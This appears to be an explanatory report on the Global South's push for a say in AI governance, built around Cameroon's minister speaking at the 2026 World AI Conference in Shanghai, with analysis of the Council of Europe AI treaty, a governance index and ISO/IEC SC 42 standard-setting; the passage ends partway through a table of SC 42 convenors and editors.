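# The Global South's Demand for a Say in AI Governance at the 2026 World AI Conference

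## Who makes AI rules, and which countries have been absent

AI governance means the laws, treaties, standards, declarations and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. A fairly small group of countries, most of them rich, has created most of it so far, and governments elsewhere want to take part. In July 2026, Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications, Minette Libom Li Likeng, told a side forum of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that developing countries must help set AI standards and not only consume foreign technology. What such a demand can achieve depends on the kind of rule and on how a government takes part in writing it.

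### The conference and the Global South

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is an annual conference and trade exhibition in Shanghai, with a diplomatic event, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, alongside it. The 2026 edition ran from 17 to 20 July. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives came from 102 countries and international organisations, and that about 80 countries and organisations took part in the High-Level Meeting. Both totals include organisations, so fewer than 102 governments sent representatives.

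The trade fair was much larger than the diplomatic part of the conference. More than 1,100 companies and 1,568 experts attended, including 432 foreign guest speakers, and the programme had nearly 160 forums. The closing ceremony included agreements on 32 AI projects in Shanghai worth more than 40.9 billion yuan (about $6 billion). The forum speeches were not binding, but the conference did produce one text with legal consequences, the agreement that 29 countries signed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai.

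"Global South" is a loose political term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It doesn't strictly follow geography, since India lies north of the equator and Australia is excluded, and there is no agreed list of members. China considers itself part of the group and has long negotiated alongside developing countries at the United Nations, where their main bloc is called the "Group of 77 and China". Others dispute this, mostly because of China's size and power. India did not invite China to its first Voice of Global South Summit in January 2023, though it invited more than 100 other governments.

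The objection is especially strong in AI. The London think tank Chatham House describes the United States and China as the dominant powers in the technology, with an outsized influence on its regulation. Whatever China's income per head, a committee in which Chinese experts draft and vote may still give Cameroon no say, so it makes sense to count the two countries separately.

### Kinds of rule and degrees of participation

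Rules for AI come in four main kinds.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A national legislature or government, or the European Union | People and companies within its reach, foreign sellers included |
| Treaty | Negotiators acting for states | The states that ratify it, once enough of them have done so |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies such as ISO, IEC and ITU | Nobody, unless a law, contract or purchaser requires it |
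| Declaration | Governments, at a summit or inside an organisation | Nobody, in law |

A country's laws often affect people beyond its borders. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the European market, including those based elsewhere. A software firm in Douala with customers in Paris may therefore have to follow a law on which Cameroon had no vote.

A government that signs a treaty states its intention to join, but the treaty becomes binding only after ratification, the later domestic approval. Ratification can take years, and some signatories never ratify. Chatham House judges enforceable AI agreements politically untenable at present for both leading powers, because Washington sees no reason to constrain its own industry by international agreement and Beijing cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights (the trained parameters of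 an AI system) and training processes.

Technical standards specify how to build, test or manage a system. The number of AI standards across ITU, ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by June 2024, according to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). This was the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert panel that the UN formed in October 2023. The panel complained that terms in routine use, such as fairness, safety and transparency, still had no agreed definitions. Whoever defines these terms will have considerable influence over which products pass a test.

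The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich economies, has recorded more than 1,300 national and international AI policies. The vast majority are not binding, according to Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. These policies still matter because binding agreements can adopt their wording. For example, the definition of an AI system in the Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI follows the OECD's almost word for word. Countries that had no part in the OECD's discussion will encounter its language in treaties and laws written by others.

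A government can have several different relations to any of these texts, which the word "participation" tends to blur. At the lowest level, a country only uses the technology and lives with rules that others made. A country is consulted if its officials can comment or speak but the drafters can ignore them. Voting means that its representatives can help approve or block a finished text. Drafting means that they propose the wording and argue over it line by line. Setting the agenda comes before all of this and means deciding what the text will cover.

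These five degrees make a rough scale, because a country may vote without helping to draft the text, or write half of it without having a vote. Hoxtell, drawing on earlier scholarship, also asks whether participants have access to information, a chance to influence agendas and outcomes, and the means to keep taking part over time. Continued participation requires money and staff, which an invitation to a single meeting does not provide.

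### The countries in none of seven initiatives

The best-known figure on absence dates from September 2024. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI took seven AI initiatives from outside the United Nations and checked which of the UN's 193 member states belonged to each. The sample consisted of:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019);
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
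- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024), from the first two international summits on AI safety.

The panel found 118 countries, 61 per cent of the total, in none of the seven. Another 21 belonged to just one.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
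|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

Cameroon is almost certainly one of the 48. It does not belong to the OECD, the G20 or the G7, and it is not among the signatories at Bletchley or Seoul. China is not one of the 44, because it belongs to the G20 and signed at Bletchley.

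The panel counted a country as taking part if it had endorsed the relevant document; membership of the European Union or the African Union alone did not count. The panel left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Including the UNESCO recommendation, which applies to all 194 of that organisation's members, would have cut the number of countries absent from every document to about zero. The 118 countries were therefore absent from the smaller groups where much of the early drafting happened, but not from every international text on AI.

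Some of the pattern results from the choice of initiatives. The panel reported that seven countries belonged to all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the members of the G7, and because the sample included a G7 statement, no other country could have belonged to every initiative. Europe's nearly perfect record is largely due to the Council of Europe's drafting group, which alone includes 46 states, among them Andorra and San Marino.

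The 118 zeros are more informative, but they do not distinguish countries that were shut out from those that chose not to join. Countries outside the G7 cannot join a G7 statement, but the OECD's principles are open to non-members, ten of which had adopted them by 2024. Some of the 118 may have lacked the officials to follow these initiatives, or seen no use in doing so. The figure also treats endorsement as membership, though a minister who signs a summit declaration may have first seen the text when it was nearly finished. Counting only the countries that drafted the texts or set the agenda would surely show more of them missing.

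The UN drew a broader conclusion from the number in its press release, which is excerpted in the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. It warned that the effects of AI risk falling on most people "without their having any say in the decisions for doing so". That may well be true, but a count of governments cannot establish it, because many people in the seven best-represented countries have no say either.

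*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, says that over 100 countries have "no meaningful voice" in AI governance. This appears to be the 2024 figure rounded, not a new count. The report describes some progress, with India and the African Union among those that actively helped shape the outcome of the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, but says that a small number of countries still dominated agenda-setting.

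One of the seven initiatives can be tracked country by country because the Council of Europe's drafting group completed a treaty with a public list of signatories.

### A treaty that outsiders may join later

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first international treaty on AI written to be legally binding. Parties agree to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, assess risks, give people a way to challenge decisions based substantially on AI, and maintain an independent overseer. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

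The Council of Europe says that its 46 members drafted the text and that the European Union and eleven other states took part. Five of these states were permanent observers at the organisation: Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States. The other six were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. The talks therefore included five Latin American countries but no African ones. China, India and Russia were also absent.

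The 46 members had the votes, but Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations and set much of the agenda. The Commission deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, so serious bargaining began only in the spring of 2023. It wanted a treaty that would not clash with the AI Act, which the EU had not yet adopted.

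The hardest dispute was over private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover them by default and let states opt out. American negotiators could accept binding rules only for public bodies and firms working on their behalf, and insisted that each state choose whether to go further. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them, and the American model won, although the United States, unlike Andorra, had no vote. Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires every party to address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell thinks the Trump administration is highly unlikely to ratify the treaty.

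Consultation was worth less than either. The organisers admitted 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry to the plenary sessions, but governments kept them out of the drafting group and classified its documents. Campaigners had little time to comment on the drafts they received, and often had to repeat their written points aloud to make sure they had been noticed. They won some concessions, including a requirement for impact assessments. A developing country with observer status and one overworked diplomat might have about as much influence.

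The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and had 21 signatories two years later. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists fifteen Council of Europe members, the European Union, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) presents the 21 signatures as a reflection of the treaty's global reach, a claim the list does not support very well. Uruguay, which signed in September 2025, is the only Latin American signatory. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru attended the talks but have not signed.

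No African country has signed, but none was eligible to, so the absence of African signatures is not evidence of a lack of interest. Article 30 restricts signature to the Council's members, the European Union and the states that took part in the negotiations, and no African state took part.

The treaty does not bind anyone yet. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026) and is still the only signatory to have done so. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members.

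Hoxtell calls the convention universally open to accession, with equal rights for every party in the conference that will oversee it. But according to the Council of Europe's guidance for governments (2025), a state that took no part in the talks can join only by invitation, and only after the treaty has entered into force. By custom, its foreign minister first writes to request an invitation. All existing parties must then consent, so any one of them can keep the state out. An invitation lapses after five years, and a state from outside the Council that joins must help pay for monitoring the treaty.

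Cameroon has some reason to care about these details, since Hoxtell lists it with Brazil, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea among the states that have expressed interest in becoming observers. There is a decent case for joining, because the treaty offers a government without its own AI rules a ready framework, reportedly without heavy administrative costs. Countries well beyond Europe have joined an earlier Council of Europe treaty, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Training is also available, and a June 2025 session on the Council's voluntary method for assessing AI risks involved 30 countries. But an independent overseer with the powers, expertise and resources the treaty requires will be expensive for a small state.

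A country that joins late would have limited power to change the text. Any party may propose an amendment, but only the Committee of Ministers, made up of the Council's own members, can approve it. Every party must then accept the amendment before it takes effect. As a party, Cameroon could therefore propose or block a change, but it could not vote on one in the Committee. The conference of the parties has yet to write its rules of procedure, and Hoxtell expects the first states that ratify the treaty to shape them. Cameroon cannot be one of those states, because it can ask for an invitation only once the treaty is in force.

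## The forum in Shanghai on 17 July 2026

Cameroon's Minette Libom Li Likeng signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July. The next afternoon, she spoke at a forum there called "Global AI Governance and Sustainable Development: Challenges and Responses". Her call for developing countries to help set AI standards comes from that speech, but only one of the four published accounts includes it. The other three give the speech a different emphasis.

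### Hosts and programme

Fudan University in Shanghai and its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance hosted the forum at the city's Expo Centre. Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, co-organised it. The Center opened during the 2025 conference. Its summary of the day, *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026), acknowledges "strong support from national and Shanghai authorities".

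Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan and the Center's executive director, presided. The summary lists opening remarks by Pan Yan, from Shanghai's economy and informatization commission, Libom Li Likeng, and Jin Li, who is both Fudan's president and the Center's director. The keynote speakers were Zhao Houlin, a former secretary-general of the ITU; Nicholas Dirks, president of the New York Academy of Sciences; and Ding Yu, a vice-president of Alibaba, which was one of the organisers. Ding described the security of Alibaba's Qoder software. Dirks warned that corporate incentives do not naturally match the public interest and called independent governance institutions indispensable, according to *Global South seeks seat at AI governance table* (2026), a report by CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster.

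The Center also released its Global AI Governance Index, a new journal, several reports and software that helps with ethics reviews. One roundtable covered ethics, trust and sustainable development, and another covered a UN-backed training network. Huang (2026) reported in *Steering AI Toward Good and Strengthening the Foundations of Global Governance*, written for People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, that the event lasted more than three hours. No account mentions a negotiated text or a vote, so the forum offered its speakers consultation at best.

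Several speakers had ties to the host. Zhao and Dirks co-chair the Center's International Advisory Board, which held its first meeting the next day, and the Center is a founding member of the training network. Chen Zhimin told CGTN that the reports would show "the perspective and stands of China and the Global South" (Wu, 2026, *World AI Conference*). The phrase presupposes that China and the developing countries share one position, which others dispute. Chen made a similar case that day in *AI for good, co-creating the future* (2026), an article in the Nigerian newspaper The Sun, writing that China had put capacity building at the centre of its AI diplomacy.

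Caixin's *U.N. Officials Urge Multilateral AI Rules to Avert Economic Divide* (2026) reports that UN officials and other leaders called for multilateral AI rules at another of the conference's forums on the same Friday.

### Four accounts of the minister's speech

According to CGTN, Libom Li Likeng said that the Global South must stop being a passive consumer of foreign technology and must no longer receive standards it had no say in. She added that AI governance cannot last without the effective participation of all countries.

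According to Huang's report for People's Daily, she asked mostly for practical help. She called for partnerships in training, research, knowledge transfer and financing, and for fair access to digital infrastructure and data, all as part of "genuine multilateralism". According to the Center's summary, she warned of cross-border security risks and insisted that governance leave no country at the margins. The summary also mentions Cameroon's own work on infrastructure, data security and skills, with attention to gender equality and cultural diversity, and her appreciation of China's "open cooperation approach".

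The fourth account is by Deng Cong, a reporter for the industry newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News. The Center republished it in English as *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026). It contains the only direct quotation from her: "AI governance requires a collective, inclusive, and genuinely multilateral approach."

| Account | A part in setting standards | Participation by all countries | Training and finance | Praise for China |
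|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGTN | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Huang | No | In general terms | Yes | No |
| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, summary | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, translation of Deng | No | Yes | No | No |

Even the quoted sentence may not be her exact words. Cameroon's official languages are French and English, so her remarks were probably translated into Chinese and then out of it again. The version of the CGTN report on Fudan's website has no quotation marks around anyone's remarks, even those that read like direct speech, so the line about consumers and standards could be a close quotation or the reporter's summary.

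Deng's article makes the attribution even less certain, because it attributes a very similar line to Zhao Houlin, that developing countries should not remain consumers of technology, recipients of rules or bearers of risk. One of the reporters may have confused the two speakers, but it is at least as likely that both said something similar. The contrast between consumers and contributors is common at such meetings, and Thailand's prime minister had used it at the opening ceremony the same day. Only one report includes her demand for a part in setting standards, while all four accounts agree that she wanted governance to include every country.

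No full text or Cameroonian report of the speech appears to be public. *Cameroon Joins the Founding States of WAICO* (2026), a notice from Cameroon's telecommunications regulator, ART, covers her signing of the treaty but does not mention the forum, though ART may have written it before the forum took place. The headline of Cameroun24's *Camtel, AWS et WAICO* mentions the treaty alongside talks between the state telecoms company, Camtel, and Amazon Web Services. *Minister Chea Vandeth Attends the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), from Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, places her in Shanghai on 18 July, when she met the Cambodian minister at a gathering of representatives from 65 countries.

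The Chinese reports also tend to present speakers as sharing their hosts' views. Huang opens with four large questions, such as how humans should live with machines that think, and presents them as the concerns that participants discussed. The questions are almost word for word those in President Xi Jinping's speech at the conference, which People's Daily (2026) printed. Xinhua's *World leaders champion AI development for good purposes, shared benefits* (2026) begins by saying that national leaders and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, regard Chinese leadership as essential. The remarks that follow are warm, but none of them describes Chinese leadership as essential.

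This is not a good reason to think the Center invented the minister's praise. She had signed China's treaty the day before, and ministers generally thank their hosts. A more serious problem is that someone who read only People's Daily would think Cameroon had come to ask for training and money, which China or any other donor could grant without giving Cameroon a vote on anything.

### What developing countries need first

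Zhao began his argument with physical infrastructure. According to CGTN, he said there was no point in talking about training local models in a country that could not afford stable electricity and networks. He also said that 2.2 billion people still lacked internet access.

His figure matched the estimate in ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025), the latest edition when he spoke. On 3 November, ITU (2026) released new estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, are online and 2 billion are offline. Internet use is 93 per cent in high-income countries but 32 per cent in low-income ones, as Wang (2026) reported for Xinhua in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*. 5G networks reach 86 per cent of people in high-income countries and 4 per cent in low-income ones.

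The same data suggest that lack of coverage explains only a small part of the problem. About 97 per cent of people live in areas with at least a 3G network, which leaves roughly 250 million without one. Even if all of them are offline, about seven in eight of the world's unconnected people live within reach of a network. They may lack a device, electricity, money, skills or any reason to go online. In low-income countries, only 57 per cent of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone. Zhao was right to talk about what countries can afford, and building more masts would not be enough to get these people online.

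In Deng's account, Zhao named standards, connectivity and partnership as his three main ideas, and wanted developing countries to help create governance frameworks. He did not recommend that Cameroon build power stations now and leave standards for later. A ministry can send an expert to a standards meeting while much of its population is offline, and the committee will keep working whether or not everyone has electricity.

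Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, came closer to recommending delay. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," he told a panel on the Saturday, according to Wency Chen's (2026) South China Morning Post report, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*. He said countries first had to be able to seize technological opportunities and join the global AI economy. At the Fudan forum, Lampros Stergioulas, who holds a UNESCO chair at The Hague University of Applied Sciences, had argued that governance must keep pace with the technology because delay creates risks. Sri Lanka's deputy minister of digital economy, Eranga Weeraratne, also disagreed with Enkhbayar in effect, considering governance necessary to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

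Part of this disagreement comes from using the same word for domestic regulation and international standard-setting. Enkhbayar was worried about rules that restrict young companies at home. Mongolia could go ten years without regulating its own companies and still want a vote on an international standard that its hospitals or exporters will have to meet. A country can often delay domestic regulation until it has an industry to regulate, but international standards are written on the committee's timetable, and a country that joins afterwards finds a finished text, much as Cameroon would with the Council of Europe's treaty.

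Sam Sethserey, who directs Cambodia's department for information and communication technology, doubted that money would decide who leads in AI and expected the leaders to be countries that can build public trust. CGTN called this one of the most provocative lines of the day, but the available figures mostly contradict it. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) cites Stanford University figures that put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. It also cites a directory that lists about 260 data centres in all of Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States.

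China is strong in AI despite having less than a twentieth of America's private investment, which slightly supports Sethserey's argument, though that comparison excludes state spending. Trust surely affects whether people will use an AI system in a clinic or a tax office, but providing the system still requires money for computers. Sethserey seems to have known this, because according to the Center's summary, he also advised governments to concentrate their investment on national priorities and to teach the whole population about AI.

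Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who heads an AI research group at Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University in Senegal, focused more on what happens after a country joins the talks. He argued that countries with very different capacities can hold a fair dialogue only if developing countries first become better negotiators, which takes steady investment in institutions and support from the countries that already have the capacity. This describes well what a newly invited ministry lacks, but the countries that can afford to train Cameroon's negotiators are often the ones they will negotiate with. Ndiaye did not seem troubled by this. In an interview that the Center republished as *Senegalese AI Expert* (2026), he praised China's openness and welcomed both the UN's dialogue on AI governance and the new organisation in Shanghai.

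Cai Cuihong, a deputy director of the Center, and Guan Hang, a doctoral candidate at Fudan, went further in a report the Center published for the forum. They argue that inclusion depends on "capability provision" and not on "seats at the table". They consider it easy to get developing countries onto a list of signatories, but say real inclusion would mean that these countries can evaluate AI models, regulate what their governments buy, build datasets and get access to computing power.

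Cai and Guan have a point about signatures. But a vote under a treaty is a right, while a country that relies on someone else's computers can lose access whenever the owner chooses. The argument also suits a government with training and infrastructure to offer. Still, Cai and Guan do more than promote Chinese policy. They count weak influence in multilateral bodies among the four main disadvantages of developing countries, and they recommend contract terms that stop foreign suppliers from locking customers in, which would restrain Chinese companies as much as American ones.

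They also doubt that the Global South can speak with one voice. They sort its members into four types:

- countries that put development first, including most members of the African Union;
- countries that balance competing sets of rules, as Southeast Asia's regional bloc, ASEAN, does;
- countries such as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which want control over their own technology and rules;
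- small states, many of them in the Pacific and the Caribbean, that depend on outside frameworks.

Cai and Guan expect these groups to cooperate loosely on particular matters, such as affordable computing or data in local languages, but think they are unlikely to form a third power beside the United States and China. If that is right, a promise to give "the Global South" a say leaves open which countries would get one, and India could be given a drafting role while Cameroon only observed.

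Khaled Ghedira, vice-president of the African Scientific, Research and Innovation Council, made the remarks at the forum that were closest to the demand CGTN attributed to the minister. He recalled an American colleague's saying that America invents, Europe regulates and the rest consume, and said it had since changed to put China beside America among the inventors. Ghedira wanted every country to be able to "co-create, co-regulate and co-consume". His joke about the inventors separated China from "the rest", which did not fit very well with the host's talk of a shared perspective.

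Ghedira appears to have meant that the UN-backed training network would make all this possible. Training could help a country create AI systems, but joint regulation would also require the people who now write the rules to share that power, which training can't make them do.

The Thai prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, made a vaguer request at the opening ceremony. According to Xinhua, he said that emerging economies must contribute actively to the future of AI and not merely consume technology from elsewhere. A country can contribute engineers, data or software without having a vote on the rules. Anutin also called for rules that let innovation flourish responsibly, but Xinhua does not mention who should write them.

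### The Global AI Governance Index

The Center's index compares 40 economies. *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026) sets out the method in Chinese, and *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026) summarises the results in English. The index's compilers wanted to correct a bias they see in earlier rankings, which rich countries tend to win because the rankings reward technical and economic strength.

The index has four dimensions of equal weight, which divide into eleven groups and then 37 indicators.

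| Dimension | Groups | Examples of indicators | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Computing power, algorithms, data | Supercomputers, research papers, connected devices | United States, 95.9 |
| Responsibility | Openness, trustworthiness | Participation in AI standards, recorded AI incidents | France, 79.7 |
| Inclusiveness | Inclusion, access, aid | Languages that models support, open-weight models, digital finance for the Global South | China, 75.1 |
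| Sustainability | Environment, economy, society | Renewable energy capacity, AI investment, public trust in AI | United States, about 76.5 |

For each indicator, the economy with the lowest value receives 0 and the one with the highest receives 100. An economy in between receives 100 × (its value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value). Where a few economies have very large totals, the compilers first take logarithms, which reduces their lead. They reverse the scale for indicators on which less is better, such as AI incidents. They then average the indicators within each group, the groups within each dimension, and the four dimensions.

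The compilers estimated missing figures from the values of economies that looked most similar in other respects, a technique called k-nearest-neighbour imputation. This is better than counting a missing figure as zero, but it works least well for countries with poor statistics and few close equivalents, which include much of the Global South.

The United States came first with 77.5 points and China second with 71.4. France followed with 57.6, Canada with 53.3, the United Kingdom with 52.1, Germany with 49.2, India with 48.0 and Japan with 45.2. The average was 39.3. Latin America, Africa and the Middle East were generally weak on capability. The United States led on 14 indicators, China led on 12, and nine other countries led on the rest.

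The Chinese host's ranking puts the United States first, and the report admits that China's rules on data are less complete than those of some other countries, so it is not crude propaganda. But the report also states that its four dimensions closely match Chinese ideas about AI governance. It begins with a quotation from Xi and ends by recommending "the Chinese approach".

The choice of dimensions helps China. Without the inclusiveness dimension, the published scores imply averages of about 83.2 for the United States and 70.2 for China, which widens the gap from 6 points to 13. China would almost certainly still be second. Its size also helps, because nine of its twelve first places are for totals or counts, such as research papers and renewable capacity, that are not adjusted for population or wealth.

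The scores for aid are especially doubtful. One indicator uses OECD data for the share of each donor's aid that comes without conditions. In those data, "untied" aid means that the recipient can buy from any country. The compilers nevertheless praise China for attaching no *political* conditions, which these data do not measure. China does not report its aid to the OECD as member countries do, so its score on this indicator is presumably an estimate.

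The index can reasonably show where computing power, research and open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) are concentrated, and what the Center thinks good governance consists of. It is much less useful for assessing the minister's complaint. Only one of the 37 indicators concerns technical standards. It counts participation in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and determines about 3 per cent of the final score. Another 3 per cent depends on whether a country has joined international principles and initiatives such as those of the OECD and UNESCO.

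A country can therefore raise its "governance" score by installing supercomputers or wind turbines, but would gain very little from winning an argument over the wording of a standard. A further 3 per cent of the score is for leading multilateral initiatives on AI capacity in the Global South, and China ranks first. When China leads an initiative on behalf of countries like Cameroon, its own score rises, while Cameroon gets no credit on that indicator for being helped.

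## Technical standards committees: who writes and votes on AI standards

Libom Li Likeng's demand for a role in setting AI standards, taken literally, concerns a handful of committees. The main one is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually called SC 42. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, run it jointly. Each country takes part through one national body, which may be a state agency, as in Cameroon, or a private association, as in the United States.

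SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025 it had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The ITU also sets AI standards, but its members are governments, and companies can submit proposals to it directly.

### The making of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records an organisation uses to control its work with AI. ISO/IEC (2023) intend it for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against the standard, but they check the organisation's procedures, so a certified company could still sell an AI system that works badly.

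The committee spent a year deciding whether to write the standard. The early dates come from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's parent committee, and the last two from ISO and IEC's catalogue entries.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | SC 42, meeting in Tokyo, sets up an advisory group on an AI management standard |
| April 2020 | SC 42 approves a study justifying the standard |
| October 2020 | SC 42 approves the project plan and gives the work to its group on foundational standards |
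| 22 September 2023 | ISO and IEC release the final draft |
| 18 December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish the standard |

A project of this kind normally goes through several stages between the plan and the final draft. The rules are in the 21st edition of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026).

1. **Proposal.** A national body or other eligible organisation submits an outline and usually suggests a project editor. Two-thirds of the committee's members that vote must approve it. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five must also promise experts.
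2. **Working drafts.** Experts whom the national bodies have nominated write the text in a working group. They act in a personal capacity and try to reach consensus without formal votes.
3. **Committee draft.** The national bodies on the committee comment on the text. The committee can circulate further drafts until it reaches consensus on the technical content.
4. **Enquiry draft.** All ISO members have 12 weeks to comment and vote, as ISO (2020) explained in a guide for delegates and experts.
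5. **Final draft.** The committee can hold another ballot, as it did for ISO/IEC 42001, or go straight to publication.

Countries that join the drafting of a standard earlier can change more of it. In October 2019, an expert could have argued that small public agencies needed a simpler standard, or none. By the autumn of 2023, the 51-page text was finished, and a national body could do little more than accept or reject it.

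The review of ISO/IEC 42001 will be another opportunity. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so this one is due for review by the end of 2028. SC 42 has asked its experts to begin their own review of its AI terminology standard 18 months before the formal one. If it does the same for ISO/IEC 42001, the important discussions will start in mid-2027.

### Counting the votes

A national body can join SC 42 as a participating member, which must vote, or as an observing member, which can read and comment on documents but cannot vote in the committee. Each participating member has one vote, so Rwanda's vote counts as much as China's.

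Under ISO's voting guidance, an enquiry draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. The second calculation includes votes from ISO members outside the committee. Abstentions are excluded from both.

Suppose that five of SC 42's 49 participating members abstain on a draft, and that 20 countries from outside the committee also vote.

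| | For | Against | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 32 | 12 | 32 ÷ 44 = 72.7% in favour: passes |
| Other ISO members | 14 | 6 | No separate test |
| All votes | 46 | 18 | 18 ÷ 64 = 28.1% against: fails |

The draft fails despite a comfortable majority in the committee, and the committee must then revise it. If two of the six opponents outside the committee had voted in favour, exactly a quarter of the votes would have been negative and the draft would have passed.

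Cameroon has more formal power than its absence from a committee might suggest. It belongs to ISO, according to the International Trade Administration's *Cameroon Country Commercial Guide*, and any full member may vote on an enquiry draft. But it can't use that vote to add text to the draft. A negative vote counts only if the country gives technical reasons, so even opposing a draft requires someone who has read it carefully.

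Developing countries could also block a draft together. If all 49 participating members voted and nobody else did, 13 votes against would block it. SC 42 reports that developing countries make up about a third of its membership. If the same share holds among participating members, they have about 16 votes. But they would have to agree to vote together, and blocking a draft would not give them a text of their own.

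### Which countries belong

SC 42 has grown quickly. It had 22 participating members in 2019, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. By December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members and 16 observers. In September 2025 there were 49 participating members and 26 observers.

The business plan gives these totals without naming the countries. An earlier public list, which must predate October 2024 because it omits Brazil, names 41 participating members. The table groups these members by the UN regions that the High-level Advisory Body on AI used to count absent countries.

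| UN regional group | Countries in the group | Participating members of SC 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 22 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 1 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| African | 54 | 5 |

The five African members were the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Ecuador was the only Latin American member until Brazil joined. The Asian members included China, India, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia. Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were not on the list, but some of them may have joined since, as membership has grown by eight.

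The pattern is similar to the one in the UN panel's count, but any national body can apply to join SC 42. Uganda and Zimbabwe did, and neither is much richer than Cameroon.

Developing countries made up about three-quarters of ISO's membership around 2014, according to ISO's *Membership manual*. Their share of SC 42 is less than half that. In the manual, ISO warned countries that were not full and active members, "you are letting others decide how standards are set". Libom Li Likeng made a similar point in Shanghai, according to CGTN.

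Membership is also a poor guide to attendance. Of the 25 participating members at the parent committee's meeting in São Paulo in May, only Nigeria and South Africa were African (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Zimbabwe, along with Tanzania as an observer, had attended the previous meeting in Chengdu in November 2025 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025), but neither went to São Paulo. The parent committee covers much more than AI, but SC 42 requires the same kind of commitment from its members.

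*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses participating membership in SC 42 as one measure of a country's standards work. Membership is easy to check, but a country that sends no experts gets the same credit as one that runs a working group.

### Who does the drafting

A convenor chairs a working group and guides it towards consensus. A project editor maintains the text of one standard and works through the comments on it. Neither may simply add a national preference to the text, but both see every argument early and have some control over what gets discussed.

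The convenors in the table are those named in the 2025 business plan, including those appointed by partner committees to joint groups. The editors are the 27 whom SC 42 reappointed in October 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Anyone with two posts is counted twice.

| Country | Convenors | Reappointed editors |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2 | 4 |
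| Japan | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 0 | 4 |
| Ireland | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 0 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 2 |
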